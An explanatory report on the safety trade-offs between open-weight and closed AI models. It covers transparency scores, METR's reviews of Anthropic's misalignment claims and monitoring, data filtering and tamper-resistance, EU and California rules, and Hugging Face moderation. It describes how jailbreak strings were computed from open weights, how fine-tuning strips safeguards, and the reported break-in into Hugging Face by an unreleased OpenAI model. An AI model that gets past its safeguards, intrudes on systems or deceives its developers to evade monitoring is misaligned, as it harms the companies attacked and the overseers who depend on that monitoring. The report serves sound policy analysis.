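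IBM accounts for most of the open-weight group's lead. Without it, the group's average falls from 50 to 39, four points above the closed average of 35. The scores by topic imply that, without IBM, the closed companies would be ahead on what happens after release. The closed group has the higher median even with IBM included, at 37 against 32.

With so few companies, the averages also depend on how each one is classified. Wan and colleagues count Mistral as closed because it kept the weights of its main model, Medium 3, although it has published the weights of others. Counting Mistral as open-weight would change the averages to 45 and 37. Meta is also hard to classify. It published the weights of Llama 4, the model in the transparency index, but had not released any from its new Muse family when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

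Who a company sells to may explain the highest transparency scores better than whether it publishes weights. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer all sell mainly to other businesses, and Writer scored 72 with a closed model. A business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the risk, so it has reason to ask what data went into the model and how the developer tested it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored 39.

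The indexes also measure different things. Most transparency indicators concern how companies build their models and how people use them, while the institute's panel judged safety practice. DeepSeek and OpenAI had similar transparency scores but disclosed different things. DeepSeek met four of the nine indicators on computing power, more than any company except IBM and Writer, but only two of the ten on risks and safeguards. OpenAI met none on computing power and seven on risks and safeguards. A developer that has released its weights probably has less to lose by explaining how it made them, while a closed laboratory can describe its safety tests without giving rivals much help in copying its model.

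The institute's campaigning on catastrophic risk might have affected its grades, since its reviewers criticised Mistral's leaders for playing that risk down. A panel that shared Mistral's doubts would presumably have given the company a higher grade. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. But the institute's views can't be the only reason Anthropic and OpenAI did well, because the gap was similar on the university researchers' ten risk and safeguard indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI scored seven points each, while DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI scored two or fewer.

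Both indexes depend heavily on what companies publish or choose to tell researchers. A developer that tests its models carefully but keeps the results private will score badly on both. Wan and colleagues warn that this may particularly affect Chinese companies, which may work with their government in ways that American researchers don't look for.

### What researchers can do with weights

Outsiders who can examine a model don't have to rely on its developer's account of it. A researcher who has the weights can record the numbers the model computes as it produces an answer, change some of them, and see how the answer changes. This can show why a model behaves as it does, which is hard to learn from its answers alone.

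Outsiders can discover some safety problems by fine-tuning a closed model through its developer's service, but they need a model's weights to look for the causes inside it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model also gave harmful advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code, an effect called "emergent misalignment". The researchers found a weaker version of the effect in an open-weight Qwen model. Only OpenAI could look for the cause inside GPT-4o, but other researchers used open-weight models to trace the bad behaviour to a pattern of internal activity, and found that they could suppress the behaviour by removing the pattern.

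Research on open-weight models can also expose flaws in closed ones. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open weights to calculate nonsensical-looking strings of text that made models answer dangerous requests. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, whose weights the researchers could not access. The research revealed the weakness to both the companies and people who wanted to exploit it.

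Downloaded weights also make tests easier to repeat, since the file doesn't change. A provider can alter or withdraw a model behind an API at any time. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that many academic papers had used. After complaints, it kept access open for researchers. To repeat a developer's own tests, researchers also need its test code and the exact questions. Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, only AI21 Labs and IBM published these for their ability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests.

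Researchers can also use open weights to build defences. They can train a model to recognise attacks, test it on private data that they couldn't send to another company, and share the finished tool.

### What API access and invited testing add

Through an API, researchers can test the product that customers use, including the filters that a closed laboratory places around its model, which they couldn't test by examining the weights. But a tester who gets a refusal often can't tell whether it came from the model or a separate filter. The tester also can't learn how the model would behave if someone stole the weights and ran it without the filters.

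Large tests cost money and may break a provider's rules. Five companies in the transparency index (Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer) disclosed that they gave outside researchers free use of their models. Another of the index's indicators is whether a company publishes a policy on legal action against researchers who test its models in good faith. Without some assurance, researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued.

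Britain's AI Security Institute could test the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro without permission once their developers had published the weights. Outsiders have neither the weights nor an API for a model that a laboratory has not released, so they can test it only if the laboratory invites them. An invitation can also cover information that the weights don't contain, such as records of how staff use the model and whether anyone monitors it.

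METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates advanced AI, does much of this work, and worked with Redwood Research to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial assessment of the danger that AI agents used inside companies might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu did not, although they too have stronger models in development than those they have released. Anyone can examine the models these four companies have released, but outsiders know much less about what happens inside them.

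### The scrutiny argument

Supporters of open release argue that more people will find a model's faults if more people can examine it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this into an economic argument. They think that AI is getting cheaper at doing work much faster than people are getting better at checking it. Unchecked work can look fine and still be wrong or harmful, and they write the amount of it that causes trouble as

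X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L.

L is the amount of work that AI agents do, s is the share that people can check, and τ is how closely the agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1. If agents do 100 units of work, people can check half of it, and τ is 0.9, then X is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100, or 5 units.

The expertise available for checking a model is

S(firm) + Ω × S(public),

where S(firm) is the developer's own expertise, S(public) is everyone else's, and Ω is how open the model is, from 0 to 1. A fully closed model gets only the developer's expertise. As Ω rises, outside researchers can attack the model, study it and repeat safety tests, so checking gets cheaper and s goes up. Open models also reach more industries, languages and legal systems, which reveals problems that a developer might never see among its own customers.

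Catalini and colleagues accept that open weights help some people misuse a model, which lowers τ. But they expect this misuse to matter less than the extra checking that open weights allow, because most users mean well and determined attackers can already get around the safeguards of closed models. They call the overall effect an empirical question and give no data to settle it.

When alignment starts out high, a small loss of alignment can cancel a fairly large gain in checking. In the illustrative example above, if open release raises the checked share from 50% to 60%, X falls from 5 to 4. If misuse also lowers average τ from 0.9 to 0.875, X goes back up to 5 and the benefit disappears.

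The average also treats every unit of bad work as equally harmful. A hundred companies that find small mistakes in a customer-service model don't make up for one group that uses the same model to shut down a hospital. The fact that most users mean well is reassuring if a model can do only modest harm, but it matters much less if the model could help a few people cause a catastrophe. Catalini and colleagues concede that openness may make extreme outcomes more likely even as it lowers the average harm, but they give the average more weight.

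Their evidence that safeguards on closed models fail is also thin. They cite social-media posts by a well-known jailbreaker, someone who tricks models into breaking their rules. The posts show that skilled people can get past the safeguards, but not how long this takes, how often it works for less skilled people or how many accounts the provider closes along the way.

Finding a fault also helps only if somebody can fix it. Open-weight models are only partly comparable to open-source software, where many people look for bugs and share the repairs. The provider of a closed model can correct a fault for every customer at once, while old copies of an open-weight model can stay in use.

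The benefit of wider use also depends on someone collecting the results. DeepSeek and Alibaba met none of the seven transparency indicators on monitoring after release, and Meta met two. A model may fail in a hospital in Brazil and a bank in Poland without anyone connecting the two failures. A closed provider has logs from all its customers and can see such patterns, though it may not disclose them.

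The research argument for openness is much stronger. Outsiders have learned things from open weights that they could not have learned through an API, and they didn't need a company's approval to publish their findings. This is good evidence that openness improves knowledge of how models work. Whether it also reduces harm depends on what the model can do and who can act on the findings.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

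Catalini and colleagues object that the safety of a closed model depends on internal processes that outsiders cannot verify. In 2026 Anthropic let METR check some of its claims about these processes.

In August Anthropic published a long *Risk Report* (2026) and kept a fuller version for internal use. In one part, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. It claims, among other things, that the models probably can't do much in secret, that dangerous hidden motives are very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably contain most of the harm.

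Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR using the report's internal version. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, a reason that gets weaker with each new model, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

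The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside researchers could not have learned this by using Claude through the API, or even by examining its weights, because the examples concerned how well Anthropic was monitoring its own models.

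Jurkovic and colleagues based their review on Anthropic's report alone and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

METR had more access for its next assessment, which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and describe the missing material in general terms.

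The reason given for the cuts is competition, which also discourages laboratories from issuing warnings. The reason may be sincere, since details of how a laboratory speeds up its research would be valuable to Moonshot or OpenAI. But it is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same details would help the public judge how fast Anthropic is moving. Only Anthropic and METR know what the missing passages contain.

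Small differences in wording can matter too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and internal versions of the August report. The public version described a large speed-up in Anthropic's research from AI, but one of less than double. The internal version gave a best estimate of slightly under double. Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower, but also considered more than double plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

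The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it can matter because laboratories attach safety measures to thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

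These reviews gave the public information it could not have got from Anthropic's own reports. They also depended on Anthropic's willingness to invite a critic back, and a laboratory under more competitive pressure could stop doing so. Outsiders could then still test its released models through the API, but they could no longer examine its unreleased models or how closely the company monitors them.

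## Control and responsibility after release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and outsiders found that it flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Four months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not replace the copies people already had. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses these two models to illustrate how much control a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights.

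| What the developer may want to do | Model behind an API | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| See how people use it | Read the logs | Not possible |
| Stop a harmful user | Suspend the account | Not possible |
| Correct a fault | Change the model for everyone | Publish a new version, which people may ignore |
| Keep the safeguards in place | Mostly possible | Not possible, because the holder can remove them |
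| Withdraw the model | Switch off the service | Delete the original files, while the copies keep working |

A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor and ban its own customers, but a banned customer can download the weights instead.

Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of open-weight text models altered to disable their safeguards. Altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless data.

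Closed laboratories also have incomplete control over their models. Many sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used one such service to undo a closed model's safety training cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes from this that restricting downloads does not fix the underlying weakness. But a provider can inspect a customer's training data, refuse the job or close the service, none of which is possible once someone has downloaded the model.

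A developer's control over its models also depends on its staff using it. In June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to the activity of models that later broke into Hugging Face, but the staff let the test continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Strict control also hinders some researchers. In Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, the Cambridge computer scientist Hanna Foerster says that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get special access to closed models than those who study defence.

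### Do bans only affect customers?

In 2023 Amodei warned Congress that nobody can monitor abuse or revoke access once a model's weights are public. Krikorian replies that revocation is part of an API contract, so it applies only to a laboratory's own customers, and the people Amodei had in mind "were never customers". DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights regardless of what American laboratories do. In an argument similar to Hall's, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica says that restrictions on American developers are unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere.

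Some dangerous people are customers of closed laboratories. The man who blew up the Cybertruck used ChatGPT, and the people Anthropic accused of distillation had accounts on its own service. Krikorian's stronger point is that a banned customer can go elsewhere.

A laboratory's ban on a user loses most of its value once an equally capable model is free to download. Suppose a laboratory bans people for trying to use its model in serious cyberattacks. Most of them can carry on with a free model if it is just as good at hacking. If free models are six months behind, the bans keep the newest abilities from these people for about six months, and software companies can use that time to repair flaws.

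But the open release itself removes this value. Krikorian's argument is therefore a good one against forbidding an American company to publish a model that Moonshot has already matched, but a poor one for publishing a model that is well ahead of every other downloadable model.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk turns this comparison into a general test:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

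Some risk exists without the release, because people already have textbooks, search engines and other models. Opponents of a release have to show what the model would add to these, and supporters have to show that the alternatives are as useful to an attacker.

How much risk a model adds depends on which other models it is compared with. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, it compared the model with both open-weight and closed ones. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the risk of Beam, an American open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, only with that of comparable open-weight models. Reflection rated Beam's risk "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, which in its scheme means that Beam makes no material difference relative to those models.

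Closed models are an awkward baseline for measuring the marginal risk of open-weight models. An open-weight model that only equals a closed one adds no new ability, but it lets people use that ability without being monitored. Its marginal risk could therefore be considerable even if the two models have identical test scores.

Reflection also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific training. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus in a laboratory. An expert then scored the plans. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and a single Kimi user accounted for about 85% of that group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The low scores are mildly reassuring, but nobody in the trial worked without a model,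 so it could not measure how much either model helps beyond what a library or a search engine provides.

Comparing each open model with earlier ones also lets risk build up. If every release adds 5% to the existing risk, and everyone considers 5% acceptable, the risk doubles after about 15 releases. Developers cannot recall published weights, so each dangerous release raises the baseline permanently. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly review the total change across releases as well as the change from the latest one.

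The framework also recommends judging an open-weight model by what a skilled, well-funded group could make it do after modifying it, and setting stricter limits than for a closed model of the same ability. The acceptable limit would depend on how well society could defend itself at the time. These standards are demanding, and Zhipu's role in writing them is significant because it is a leading open-weight developer. But the framework leaves the decision to an overall judgement, so two developers could apply it honestly to the same model and disagree.

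### Filtering the training data

Casper and colleagues group the technical safeguards for open-weight models by stage, starting before training. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it and there is less for anyone to restore.

Until recently, filtering dangerous material out of training data was the most promising safeguard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering out text on biological hazards made a model over ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as adding safeguards after training did. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead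 of whole documents. In their largest models, this reduced performance on medical text as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have, and the effect grew with model size.

Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose developers left out large sets of viral data.

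The evidence that filtering has lasting effects has weakened, though. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known pair of filtered and unfiltered models and found that the filtered model's apparent resistance to tampering may have little to do with the missing data. That pair was one of the main pieces of evidence for filtering, but it was the only one the study tested at full size, so filtering may still work better elsewhere.

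OpenAI's researchers also found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. It is poorly suited to preventing hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A model that never learned a subject can answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook or lets it search the web. Filtering can still reduce what a model knows at release, which helps against casual misuse.

### Safeguards that resist later changes

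A developer can also try to train a model so that harmful changes take more work. Inventors of these defences often report that they survive training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps of harmful training when other researchers attacked them. A step is one small adjustment of the weights and can use many examples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The outside tests deserve more trust, since inventors tend to test the attacks they designed the defence to resist. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

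A newer approach suppresses unwanted knowledge during a model's initial training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined this with filtering, again using medicine as a stand-in for unwanted knowledge. Bringing the resulting one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

That is a large improvement, but it was shown on a model a few hundred times smaller than Beam, and other researchers have had little time to attack it. Twenty times a small cost can also be small. Casper and colleagues doubt that resisting even thousands of training steps would seriously hinder an attacker, because that much training is quick and cheap.

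### Testing modified versions

If people can change a model after release, testing the original reveals only part of the danger. *TamperBench* (2026), which provides a common set of tests for altered models, notes that evaluators often examine only the original.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release by training versions of it to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology and hacking. These versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" capability level. In biology, they may have been slightly better than existing open-weight models. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the weights.

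*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models did about as well, and the top models were within five points of estimated human expert performance. The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss-120b was small partly because other developers had already published models that were nearly as good as experts on this test.

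Such tests can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. They reveal only the abilities that testers manage to bring out, and someone with better data or newer tools may bring out more. Researchers have not agreed on which changes to test, and small differences in settings can alter the result. Even so, a developer that skips these tests knows less about the model it releases.

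### Staged release

A developer can give a few people access first and publish the weights later. While the model is available only through an API, the developer can watch for unexpected uses, give defenders time to prepare, and cancel the release of the weights if something goes wrong.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. It first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that developers should widen access at each step only when the evidence supports it. The company published the weights of its Inkling model in July but held back those of the lighter Inkling-Small until after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*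 (2026).

Staged release delays the publication of a model's weights, but publication is still irreversible, and nobody has measured how much harm staging prevents. Someone planning serious misuse has good reason to wait until they can download the weights and use the model without being logged, so a trial period without incidents is weak evidence of what will happen afterwards. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends publishing weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a "sufficient time period", but a developer with close rivals will be tempted to call a short period sufficient.

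Some researchers want to keep part of a model on the developer's servers, or to encrypt it so that it runs only with the developer's help. The first option slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Existing encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while Beam has roughly ten thousand times as many.

### Tracking copies and derivatives

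After publication, researchers can try to trace where a model has gone. A developer can hide an identifying mark in the weights, and statistical comparisons can show whether one model descends from another. If a popular model has a serious fault, these methods could help identify its descendants and warn the people who use them.

Ordinary modifications often make the marks undetectable. Checking every pair of models on a platform as large as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and users upload new models every day. Current methods also struggle with models that combine several parents. Tracking covers only published copies, so it would miss a version that a criminal group keeps on its own computers.

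### What open-weight developers report

Casper and colleagues checked whether developers mention these safeguards. They took the ten organisations whose open-weight language models had the most downloads and read the documentation for each one's most popular model family of 2025.

| Safeguard | Developers that mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Filtering or selecting data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist later changes | 0 |
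| Testing modified versions | 1 (OpenAI) |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Tracking copies | 0 |

Of the six developers that mentioned data, two wrote three sentences or fewer about it and only IBM wrote a full section. DeepSeek and Zhipu mentioned none of the five safeguards. A developer may have used a safeguard without reporting it, but users and regulators can't rely on safeguards they don't know about.

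Practice has improved somewhat since then, as Zhipu's staged release shows. Reflection devoted nearly 40 pages of its Beam report to safety. But the biological, chemical and hacking tests behind its ratings used Beam as Reflection had trained it, not modified versions that other people might make. Reflection filtered out sexual content, unnecessary personal data and material for cyberattacks, but deferred filters for other specific harms to future models.

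Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observed in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can publish a model after minimal evaluation, even if another company would consider it too dangerous to release. No common standard requires more evaluation.

### Who is responsible along the chain

Suppose a clinic's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. Zhipu trained the original model, a hosting platform distributed it, a software company fine-tuned it on medical text, the clinic put it in front of patients, and a patient followed the advice. Each of them controlled something different:

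- Zhipu could test the original model and describe its limits, but it didn't know about the clinic.
- The platform could display Zhipu's warnings and apply its own rules to uploads, but it couldn't see the conversations.
- The software company may have weakened the safeguards by accident. It was also in the best position to test the finished product.
- The clinic could have made a doctor check the answers.
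- The patient probably had no way to tell that anything was wrong.

If the model had been closed, one laboratory would have done both Zhipu's job and the platform's. It would have had a contract with the software company and perhaps logs of the conversations. The software company and the clinic would still share responsibility, but an investigator would have more records and fewer organizations to examine.

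Deliberate misuse is harder to deal with. The obvious person to blame is whoever commits a crime with the model, but they may be anonymous or abroad. Someone else may have removed the safeguards and published the altered model, making it available to people who couldn't have altered it themselves. The original developer often forbids such uses in its licence, but licences are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes despite an explicit ban. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that oversight of open models relies on users volunteering information, which malicious users will not do.

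Tse and colleagues want modifiers, hosts and deployers to have their own safety procedures, since the developer's controls don't come with the weights. They consider it unsettled who is liable when someone modifies a model to do harm. A sensible starting point is to hold each party responsible for the risks it could foresee and reduce. The developer's share would include risks from foreseeable changes to the model, because it can't do anything about them after publication.

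### European duties

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including a Chinese company that posts its model's weights for download. Open-source models are partly exempt.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, open-source | Model with systemic risk |
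|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Act doesn't require developers to publish the training data and code, though a stricter definition of open source would. DeepSeek's MIT licence qualifies, but Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open probably doesn't, because it requires large companies to negotiate separately.

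The exemption disappears for models with systemic risk, meaning those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the European Commission can also designate smaller models. A common estimate of training effort is six calculations per active parameter per token. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its parameters at a time and learned from 23.8 trillion tokens, so its first and longest training stage took about

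6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations,

or a third of the threshold, before counting later stages. An efficient developer may therefore stay below the line with a fairly strong model.

People who change a model enough can become providers themselves. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning that weakens safeguards normally takes far less, so a person who publishes the resulting model will rarely take on the original developer's duties.

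The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, makes allowances for open weights. Özcan and colleagues note that it acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release, and puts more emphasis on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on a model. The code also contains a form of marginal-risk test, under which a developer need not meet its security requirements for a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

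### California's duty and unreleased models

California's law on reporting critical safety incidents makes no exception for open weights. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. They must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An open-weight developer may discover an incident late or never, because it has no logs of what people do with their copies.

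The European and Californian rules treat an unreleased model differently. In Europe, the duties to report serious incidents and secure a model depend on the company placing it on the market. The Next Web points out that these duties may not cover the July intrusion into Hugging Face, because OpenAI says that an internal research model it had never released carried out most of it. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. This exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a product, so it fits an accidental escape poorly, although a lawyer could argue that it applies once a test reaches another company's servers.

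California's law does apply to unreleased models, but only some incidents count. The developer must report:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
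- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

An unreleased model could break into another company and copy its private code without meeting any of the first three conditions. The fourth might apply if the model had also deceived its developer, but the developer is the first to judge whether the deception was serious enough to report.

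## Hugging Face as a distribution point

A hosting platform can sometimes act on a dangerous model when the model's developer can't or won't. Hugging Face decides which models stay on the Hub, what warnings appear beside them and which visitors see first. In September 2026 the company agreed to sell itself to Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips and also publishes its own models.

### What the platform can do

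| Tool | What triggers it | Who decides | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content rules and takedowns | A complaint, or a discovery by staff | Hugging Face | Copies already downloaded or hosted elsewhere |
| Gated access | Someone asks to download the files | The owner of the repository | Files that an approved person passes on |
| Scanning | An upload | Automatic scanners, then staff | New tricks, code stored elsewhere and harmful answers from the model |
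| Model cards | The uploader writes one | The uploader | People who don't read it |
| Search and ranking | Someone browses or searches | Hugging Face, using signals from users | People who have a direct link |

Hugging Face's content rules ban malware, harassment, sexual material involving children and sexual images of people who didn't consent to them. Staff can ask an owner to change a repository, add a warning, restrict access or disable it. The rules don't appear to set a level of hacking or biological ability above which Hugging Face would refuse a model. A model could therefore comply with them even if a closed laboratory considered it too dangerous to sell.

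A takedown works best if it comes early. In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan to Hugging Face, having trained the model on posts from a notoriously abusive message board. Hugging Face disabled downloads within days, but by then people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and copies remained available on other sites. Models banned elsewhere can also end up on Hugging Face. In 2025 Civitai, a platform for image models, banned models made to imitate real people, and 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

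Hugging Face doesn't appear to publish regular counts of model removals and the reasons for them, so it is hard to say how often it removes models. Outsiders also can't tell whether a month with few removals means that few people broke the rules or that staff caught few of those who did.

The owner of a Hugging Face repository can gate it, so that people must share their username and email address to request the files. The owner can approve requests one at a time or have them all approved automatically. Meta gated its Llama models this way. With automatic approval, the owner learns who has the files but keeps hardly anyone out.

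Hugging Face scans each upload for known malware and for weight files that can run hidden code. By April 2025, Protect AI, a security company that does some of this scanning, had checked about 1.4 million repositories and found something suspicious in 51,700 models. Many of these findings may have been harmless, and Hugging Face has usually attached a warning to flagged files instead of blocking them. The scanners look for code that could attack the user's computer, but they don't test whether a model would help its user attack other people.

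### How complete model cards are

Hugging Face provides a template for model cards but doesn't require uploaded models to have one. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 cards on the Hub. Fewer than half of the models had a card, although those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads. Developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often, so a typical card was more useful for using a model than for learning how it might fail.

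Disclosure of training data has since become less common among the models people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the Hub's download history, found that models with disclosed, available training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. The figures cover 2,875 models that were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. Because the study weights models by downloads, the share could have fallen because people switched to models from developers who had always disclosed less, even if no developer became more secretive.

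Hugging Face could require a completed model card before it displays a model. This would expose missing information, but staff would still have to check whether the answers were true, and the platform is so large that they could check only a small fraction. Ranking well-documented models higher would take less work. Developers may also want to write better cards to attract users, since downloads tended to rise after Liang's team added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had thin ones or none.

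### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a malicious imitation on Hugging Face, which it described in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The uploader had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run an included program, which stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers.

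The imitation topped Hugging Face's trending list. In under 18 hours it collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, nearly all of them probably fake. HiddenLayer found that 657 of the 667 accounts behind the likes had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and some digits. The download count is therefore a poor measure of how many people the program harmed, and HiddenLayer gave no estimate of victims.

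Several of the platform's protections failed together. The model card made the imitation look trustworthy because it was a good card written for someone else's model. The scanners did not keep the program off the site, perhaps because its most harmful part was stored elsewhere and was downloaded only after the user ran it. The ranking system then showed the imitation to more people. The Safetensors format could not have helped, because the attackers asked people to run a program separate from the weights.

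HiddenLayer reported the repository to Hugging Face, which confirmed that the repository broke its rules and removed it by the next day. The Hacker News (2026) also reported that Hugging Face had disabled access. But removal did not help people who had already run the program. HiddenLayer told them to treat their computers as fully compromised, wipe them and change every password.

An earlier takedown might have prevented the attack. HiddenLayer found six other repositories with a nearly identical program, which fetched its instructions from the same web address. A different account had uploaded them on 24 April under names that imitated popular models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's. If Hugging Face had found the April uploads, it could have searched new uploads for that address and probably caught the imitation of Privacy Filter before it trended.

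Hugging Face could fairly easily keep new repositories off the trending list until someone has checked them, ignore likes from newly created accounts, or flag model cards that nearly copy those of well-known developers. Attackers would adapt, and honest newcomers would have to wait longer for attention, but even a one-day delay would have been longer than the 18 hours this imitation took to reach the top of the list.

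### Who supplies the models

Chinese developers are now the largest national group of suppliers. *American models broke into Hugging Face* (Stan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNBC in August that Chinese models made up 41% of the platform's downloads over the previous year. Delangue also said that China had overtaken the United States in both monthly and total downloads because Chinese laboratories were building on one another's published work while American ones were "building in silos". Stan notes that this argument is convenient for a company that hosts open models.

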